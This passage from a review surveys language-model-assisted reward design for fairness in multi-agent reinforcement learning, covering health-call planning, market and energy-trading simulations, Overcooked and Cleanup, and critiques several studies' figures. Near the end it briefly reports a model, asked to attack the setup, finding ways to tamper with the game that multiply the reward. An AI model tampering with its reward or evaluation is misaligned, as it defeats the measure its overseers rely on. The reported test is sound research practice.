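A mother who is both old and poor counts under two clauses, but no clause covers a mother who is neither unless somebody adds one to protect her. A user could also gain influence by splitting one wish into two clauses. Verma and colleagues suggest that the method could combine requests from several users. Each user's request would then count, but the users in their example are health workers, so the mothers would still depend on what those workers ask for.

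### Keeping the organisation's objective

In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe keep the organisation's usual reward and use the language model only to set a small bonus or penalty for each feature a mother might have. The planner adds that amount to the reward when it calls a mother with that feature. After each round, the model gets written feedback on which bonuses to raise or lower, so nobody has to set an explicit weight between the old objective and the new preference.

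The bonus rewards a call whether or not the mother listens, so success means that the preferred group receives a larger share of the calls, even if those calls achieve little.

The researchers tested the method on 800 simulated mothers with 400 calls a round. Low-income mothers received 22 percent of the calls under the usual reward and 75 percent when the researchers told the planner to favour them. This is a large overshoot, since Xiong and Tambe describe the preferences as slight and the printed prompt sets a target of 50 percent. Still, the total reward was steadier over five rounds than with the original loop, where it dropped sharply once.

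Xiong and Tambe also prove that the process converges to a result that is Pareto-optimal between these two aims. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The planner always finds the best possible policy for a given reward. Planners for thousands of mothers normally rely on approximations such as the Whittle index.
- The problem is convex, which here means that a policy that no small change can improve is also the best overall.
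- The language model's preference corresponds to some fixed weight between the two aims, even though nobody states it.
- The written feedback points in roughly the right direction on average.

A printed log casts doubt on the last assumption. The preference was for older mothers, and the first round raised their share of the calls from 47.6 to 53.3 percent. The feedback included both a statement that the 50 percent target had been reached and a recommendation to raise the bonus to reach it. Gemini returned the same bonuses in the second round. The results changed slightly, presumably by chance, and the feedback contained the same recommendation.

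Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee is modest. A policy that maximises the original objective and ignores the preference is normally Pareto-optimal too. Pareto optimality here also considers only the organisation's objective and the stated preference, so a Pareto-optimal policy can still cause some mothers to lose calls that would have helped them.

### Who should choose the objective

The main argument for favouring the planner's objective is that the planner knows more. Xiong and Tambe argue that an organisation's objective often reflects long consultation and years of experience. The planner also sees the whole budget, while a health worker may see only one district. But experience shows how well an objective serves the purpose the organisation chose, not whether the people affected would have chosen the same purpose.

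Those people may also disagree with one another. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people to define respectful behaviour for an agent that picks apples in a small grid of four orchards with different owners. The system showed each person a varied sample of the agent's behaviour and asked for explanations. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed which features the person cared about and suggested others, such as whether the agent stole apples or helped to pick up rubbish. A language model used the conversation to label new behaviour. Another nine people did the same for ethical decisions by self-driving cars.

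The definitions varied widely in both studies, and the personal reward models captured them significantly better than the baselines. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) report in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that the reflective conversation improved accuracy by 9 to 12 percent.

Blair and colleagues warn that pooling everyone's feedback into one reward model can suppress minority views. If 12 people object to an agent entering a neighbour's orchard and nine object only to theft, a model that follows the majority will apply the stricter rule every time. Separate models keep the disagreement visible, but if all 21 people share one agent, someone still has to combine their models, which again requires a social welfare function.

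Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, work out one way to do this. People report what the goods are worth to them and also how much they dislike inequality. The value of an outcome to one person is

payoff − b × (how far others are ahead, on average) − c × (how far others are behind, on average)

where b and c are that person's own weights. The planner maximises the sum of these values.

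Suppose Ana and Ben can divide a plot of land that is worth 10 to her and 9 to him, and both have weights of 0.1. Giving Ana everything produces the highest total payoff, 10, but subtracting 1 for each of them because of the inequality reduces the value to 8. The planner instead divides the land so that each gets a payoff of 4.74, which has a value of 9.47. Compared with giving Ana everything, this lowers the total payoff by only about 5 percent but lowers Ana's payoff by more than half.

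Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss in total payoff grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people there are. But one person's payoff can fall to almost 1/n of what it was, where n is the number of people. A small loss in total payoff therefore does not show that the change is acceptable to everyone.

People may also have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana doesn't mind inequality and Ben's true b is 0.04, giving Ana everything has a value of 9.6, so Ben gets nothing. By claiming his b is 0.1, he lowers that value to 9 and receives half of the total payoff. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers, and *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists strategic feedback as a topic for future research. The designer also makes an important choice by adding up the values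 instead of, say, maximising the smallest one.

A rule fixed and published in advance is harder to manipulate than one chosen after the scores are known. Someone who has seen the scores for F and G can pick the winner by choosing between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Publishing the rule also gives a mother who gets no call something definite to challenge. But a bad rule does harm for longer if it is fixed, and its effects are hard to foresee. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that the best policy can change greatly with the value of p. They compute a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. An organisation could show the people affected what each of these policies would do, which is easier to discuss than the value of p.

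For a programme like ARMMAN, it seems best to let health workers make requests within limits the organisation has published. Those limits should include the social welfare function and the largest loss any group may suffer, and the mothers should have a say in both. The limit on losses matters most for groups that no request mentions, because neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule gives those groups any weight.

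## Several learners and repeated decisions

The ARMMAN planner decides for every mother at once, and the agent in the matrix games chose for both players. In a market or a negotiation, each party may have its own agent learning from its own reward. Even if a language model labels every outcome correctly, these agents may not reach the best one, because no single agent can choose the outcome.

### A bonus for the best outcome

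Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each keeps its own payoff as its reward, and both receive a bonus b whenever the language model labels the outcome as best for total welfare. If the labels are right, only mutual cooperation earns the bonus:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 + b, 3 + b | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

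A player who abandons mutual cooperation gets 5 instead of 3 + b, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once b is at least 2. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large b is, because a player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0 and gets no bonus. The bonus thus turns the game into a coordination problem much like Stag Hunt.

If the other player cooperates with probability β, cooperating earns (3 + b)β on average and defecting earns 1 + 4β. Cooperating is better when

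β > 1 / (b − 1)

With a bonus of 3, an agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting only if the other player cooperates more than half the time. With a bonus of 11, the other player needs to cooperate only about one time in ten. Agents that start by choosing at random cooperate about half the time, so they would probably both learn to defect with a bonus of 2.5 and to cooperate with a bonus of 5.

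Wrong labels make coordination harder. If the language model also gives mutual defection a positive label, a player with a bonus of 3 should cooperate only if the other player cooperates more than 80 percent of the time.

A graded bonus can solve the problem. Suppose each player receives its own payoff plus c times the sum of both payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 6c and defecting earns 5 + 5c. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5c and defecting earns 1 + 2c. If c is greater than 2, cooperating is better in both cases, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

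### Fairness scores for traders

*FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) added graded bonuses of this kind to a simulated market. In each episode, the sellers post a price and a quantity without seeing one another's offers, and the buyers then divide their demand among the offers. A seller's ordinary reward is its profit minus penalties for unsold stock and unmet demand. A buyer's ordinary reward is the negative of what it spends, minus the same penalty for unmet demand.

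After the episode, a program puts the prices, quantities and profits into a prompt. A language model, which the paper doesn't name, returns a score from 0 to 1 for fairness to each buyer and another for fairness between the sellers. The training program adds these to the ordinary rewards:

seller's reward = ordinary reward + λ₁ w₁ × (average buyer score) + λ₂ w₂ × (seller score) × (own share of units sold)

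buyer's reward = ordinary reward + λ₁ w₁ × (own buyer score)

The constants w₁ and w₂ set the size of the bonuses. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise from 0 to 1 during training, so that the agents learn to trade before fairness counts fully. The researchers tested the method with two sellers and one buyer for 20,000 episodes, and compared it with a run in which both weights stayed at 0:

| Measure | With fairness scores | Without |
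|---|---|---|
| Fairness to the buyer | 0.88 | about 0.35–0.40 |
| Fairness between the sellers | 0.87 | about 0.35–0.40 |
| Demand met | in full in 92.1% of episodes | about 70% |
| Sellers' results | profit margins of 24–26% | Seller 2's profit about 35% higher than Seller 1's |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the scores come from the same language model that supplied the bonuses. They show that the traders learned to score well with that model. The other two rows don't depend on its scores, but the figure for demand is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Seller 1 starts with 8 to 25 units, Seller 2 with 10 to 30, and the buyer wants 20 to 50. If the simulator draws these numbers independently and uniformly, the sellers together have enough stock in only about 56 percent of episodes, so either the ranges or the measure must differ from the description.

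Jadhav and colleagues also argue that the traders changed their behaviour exactly when the weights rose. They say λ₂ reaches full strength at around episode 4,500, but under their stated schedule this should happen at episode 16,000, after 80 percent of training.

The comparison also can't show that a language model was necessary, although the paper calls its feedback "essential", because the alternative had no fairness bonus. The researchers could have used a formula to calculate a bonus from the gap between the sellers' profits, using the same record of trades, but they didn't test one.

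The formula for sellers is also flawed because it can reward a seller for taking sales from its rival, even when the fairness scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose two sellers each have half the sales and the seller score is 1, so each gets half of the available bonus. If one seller raises its share of sales to 60 percent and the score falls to 0.9, its part of the bonus rises to 0.54 while the other's falls to 0.36. The first seller gains from this change unless the score falls below about 0.83.

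The same group's follow-up, *Scalable Fairness Shaping* (2025), applies the method to households that sell spare solar power to their neighbours. Every simulated hour, the language model scores how little the households rely on the grid, how evenly the sellers share the sales, and how close together the prices are. In a 30-day test with three households with solar panels and two without, 54 percent of the traded energy came from neighbours, and the three sellers earned between $169.50 and $176.90. In a 90-day test with ten sellers, the three households without panels paid 27 to 28 percent less than if they had bought everything from the grid. With data from real European homes, the saving was about 30 percent.

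Neighbours may save this much by trading even without a language model scoring them. The study compares the results with buying only from the grid and with a market without trade between neighbours, but not with trade under ordinary rewards. Some of the money figures also look wrong. In the ten-seller test, the three buyers' reported monthly bills add up to $2,790 over 90 days, while the whole community traded 4,220 kilowatt-hours. Even if those three had bought all of it, they would have paid 66 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the highest price a seller could ask.

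### Reward code for teams

A generated reward can also lead agents on the same team to compete, a problem that Urgun and Gungor (2026) call "incentive drift" in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. For example, a reward program might give extra points to whichever cook delivers a soup. Two cooks could then fight over finished soups instead of preparing the next one.

The researchers studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and the team gets 20 points for each soup it delivers. A language model writes a program that gives each cook extra rewards for intermediate steps. They tested four candidate programs in each of two rounds, training new agents on each program, and chose the winner by the team's score alone. A program that made the cooks compete would therefore win only if the team still delivered many soups.

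The language model also receives diagnostics. One measures how unevenly the program rewards the two cooks. If S₁ and S₂ are their total extra rewards, then

imbalance = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

so totals of 9 and 3 give 0.5. Another is the correlation between the two cooks' extra rewards from step to step, which Urgun and Gungor read as a sign of shared incentives. A low correlation need not mean conflict, though. If one cook passes an onion and the other puts it in the pot a few steps later, they earn their rewards at different moments although they are cooperating well.

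The best programs raised the team's score in all four kitchens:

| Kitchen | Points for soups only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The imbalance also fell in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to hand ingredients to each other. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the diagnostics from the effect of trying again. The agents in the first column had no intermediate rewards, so much of the gain may come from having any intermediate rewards at all. Urgun and Gungor present incentive drift as a risk but don't report it in their own runs.

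*GARDEN* (Urgun, October 2026) used a stronger comparison and tested whether one program can serve a family of tasks. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, developed the program on three scenarios. The model could read the game's code, write its own analyses of recorded play and run up to two trial trainings per candidate. After three rounds of two candidates each, a fixed rule picked the program with the best average improvement over the game's built-in rewards. Urgun then used the unchanged program to train new agents on two scenarios that the language model had not seen, with ten random seeds each.

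In Overcooked, the program raised the team's score by 58.2 percent in one new kitchen and 52.5 percent in the other. The second family was a combat game. The table shows the percentage of battles won in its two new scenarios, along with two simpler ways of revising the program:

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of ten | Average | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 | none |
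| Revision in the style of *Eureka* | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 18 |
| Revision from fixed reports | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 | 155 |

Against 11 marines, the advantage over the built-in rewards is too large to doubt. GARDEN's lead of 5.7 points over the fixed reports is less certain, because Urgun ran each search for a program only once. The ten seeds show how much training varies with a given program, but another search might have found a better or worse program. GARDEN also used more than eight times as many queries. Urgun acknowledges that one of the "new" combat scenarios had appeared in pilot tests.

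In one development run, the team won only 22 of 256 battles of five marines against six with the model's first draft of the reward. After reviewing the recorded fights and finding missed chances to fire, the model removed the penalties that each marine received for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. The team then won 238 of 256 battles. The penalties had given each marine a reason to save itself at the team's expense, so they are a plausible cause of the early losses, but the run can't isolate their effect because the other terms changed too.

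### A successful team can be unfair

Both studies measure success by a score the whole team shares. That score doesn't change if one cook does all the walking while the other stands by the stove. An uneven split of the work hardly matters for simulated cooks, but it does matter when each agent acts for a different person.

Researchers often study the problem in sequential social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices over many steps leave everyone worse off. In one of them, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) points out that some agents often end up only cleaning and never receive a reward from the task. Training every agent on the group's average return makes this worse. If eight agents pick ten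 apples each and two only clean, the average is eight apples, the same as if all ten agents had picked eight.

Some training methods let the pickers pass part of their reward to the cleaners. Kim and Sycara object that these gifts exist only as a training signal, so a cleaner still has no apples. Their method does not change the reward, but changes how each agent learns from it. At every update, it calculates one change to the agent's policy that would raise the agent's own return and another that would raise the group's. If the two conflict, it favours whichever return is currently lower and removes the part of that change that would harm the other. A full-time cleaner would therefore shift towards picking apples, as far as it can without lowering the group's return. They prove that all agents' returns converge to the same value if such conflicts keep recurring and the update steps are small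 enough.

Measures of fairness can also help a language model without being part of any reward. In Gallego (2026), *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes the agents' policy itself as a program, and ten copies of it play together. After each test, the model receives its program and the average reward per agent, and revises the program. In a second version it also receives four social measures:

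- efficiency, the group's total reward per step
- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards, which is higher if the apples last
- peace, the average number of agents that rivals have not temporarily knocked out of the game

The prompt tells the model to maximise the reward per agent in both versions, so the social measures are only information. In Cleanup they helped considerably:

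| Model | Feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | with social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | with social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |

(Equality can fall below 0 because cleaning costs a point here, so some agents finish with a negative total.)

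Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. With too few cleaners, pollution stops the apples from growing, and with too many, the extra cleaning loses more reward than it produces. The reward may be the same in both cases, but sustainability is low in the first and equality is low in the second, so the model can use the extra measures to work out whether it needs more or fewer cleaners. Gathering, a game about sharing apples that grow back by themselves, doesn't have this ambiguity, and the measures made almost no difference to efficiency there. The explanation fits the results, but each version was run only three times, and Gemini's ranges in Cleanup overlap (1.16 to 2.57 with the reward only and 1.44 to 3.49 with the measures).

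The same measures are poor protection against cheating. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the set-up, it found five ways to tamper with the game. Some of these multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the measured social outcomes.

### Taking turns

Equality in Cleanup depends on totals over a thousand steps, whereas each matrix-game label applied to a single outcome. The difference matters even in a simple version of Battle of the Sexes. If both players choose the first player's favourite activity, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2. These payoffs are reversed if both choose the second player's favourite, and both players get 0 if they choose differently. If they alternate between the two favourites, each averages 2.5, but if they always choose the first player's, they average 3 and 2.

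Labeling each round separately can't distinguish these two patterns. Both good outcomes have a sum of 5 and a smallest payoff of 2, and both are Pareto-optimal, so an agent rewarded for any of these objectives receives a 1 every time, whether or not the players take turns. Rewarding equality doesn't distinguish the patterns either, because the only equal outcomes are again those in which both players get nothing.

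Separate learners also need a way to know whose turn it is. If each tosses its own coin, they choose the same activity only half the time and average 1.25 each. Either a round number that both can see or someone who decides for them would be enough.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use a decider of this kind, which they call a mediator. In each round, the mediator names a leader, who chooses first, and the other player responds. The mediator is also a learning agent, and it tries to maximize the smallest expected return. It sees what each player has earned so far, so it can give the lead to someone who has fallen behind or reward a leader who has acted fairly. A fixed rule of alternation is less reliable when the game has a known end. The last leader has no reason to be considerate, which gives the leader before less reason too, and this effect can continue back to the first round and prevent cooperation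 throughout the game.

### Two ways to average

Once chance is involved, "fair over time" can mean two things. One can take each player's expected total and then apply the social welfare function, or apply it to the totals of each run and then take the average. For the minimum, these are

fairness of expected returns: min( E[U₁], E[U₂] )

expected fairness: E[ min(U₁, U₂) ]

where U₁ and U₂ are the players' totals. The table compares four policies over ten rounds of the game above, assuming that one planner chooses for both players:

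| Policy | Smallest expected total | Expected smallest total | "Yes" labels for Rawlsian fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3, 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| One coin toss decides all ten rounds | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| A new coin toss each round | 25 | 23.8 | 10 |
| Alternate | 25 | 25 | 10 |

All four policies get the same rating from labels on single rounds. Only the policy with a permanent favourite fails the first measure, while the second also distinguishes the other three from one another.

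Researchers disagree about which measure to use. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the fairness of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* instead maximises the expected welfare of the totals. The second row of the table gives a reason to doubt the first view. After a single toss, one player gets 30 and the other 20, and the loser may not be consoled by having had an equal chance. Expected welfare seems the better aim when the same people meet repeatedly and could have taken turns. If there is one indivisible prize and no second round, a fair lottery may be the best option available, and it counts as fair when measured by expected returns.

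The choice determines what input a labeller needs. For expected fairness, the input must include the totals so far. Each round's reward can then be the increase in the smaller total. Under alternation, the totals go from 0, 0 to 3, 2 and then to 5, 5, so the first two rewards are 2 and 3. Over ten rounds the rewards add up to 25, compared with 20 for a permanent favourite. The agent also needs the totals as input, because they show whose turn it is. Even with that input, the problem can be hard to solve in larger settings. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that for Nash welfare, even finding an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable.

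A labeller can't judge whether expected returns are fair from a single run, even with a complete record of it. Totals of 30 and 20 could mean that the first player won a fair toss or that the first player always wins. The labeller needs each player's average over many runs of the same policy. After 100 runs, a fair toss would usually bring both averages within 1 point of 25, while a player who always wins would still average 30. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* notes that this kind of fairness can't be split into rewards for single steps. A designer could show the language model the averages after each batch of runs and give more weight in the next batch to the player who is behind. The agent might then swing from favouring one player to favouring the other, so the designer would also have to check that it settles on a policy that is fair to both.
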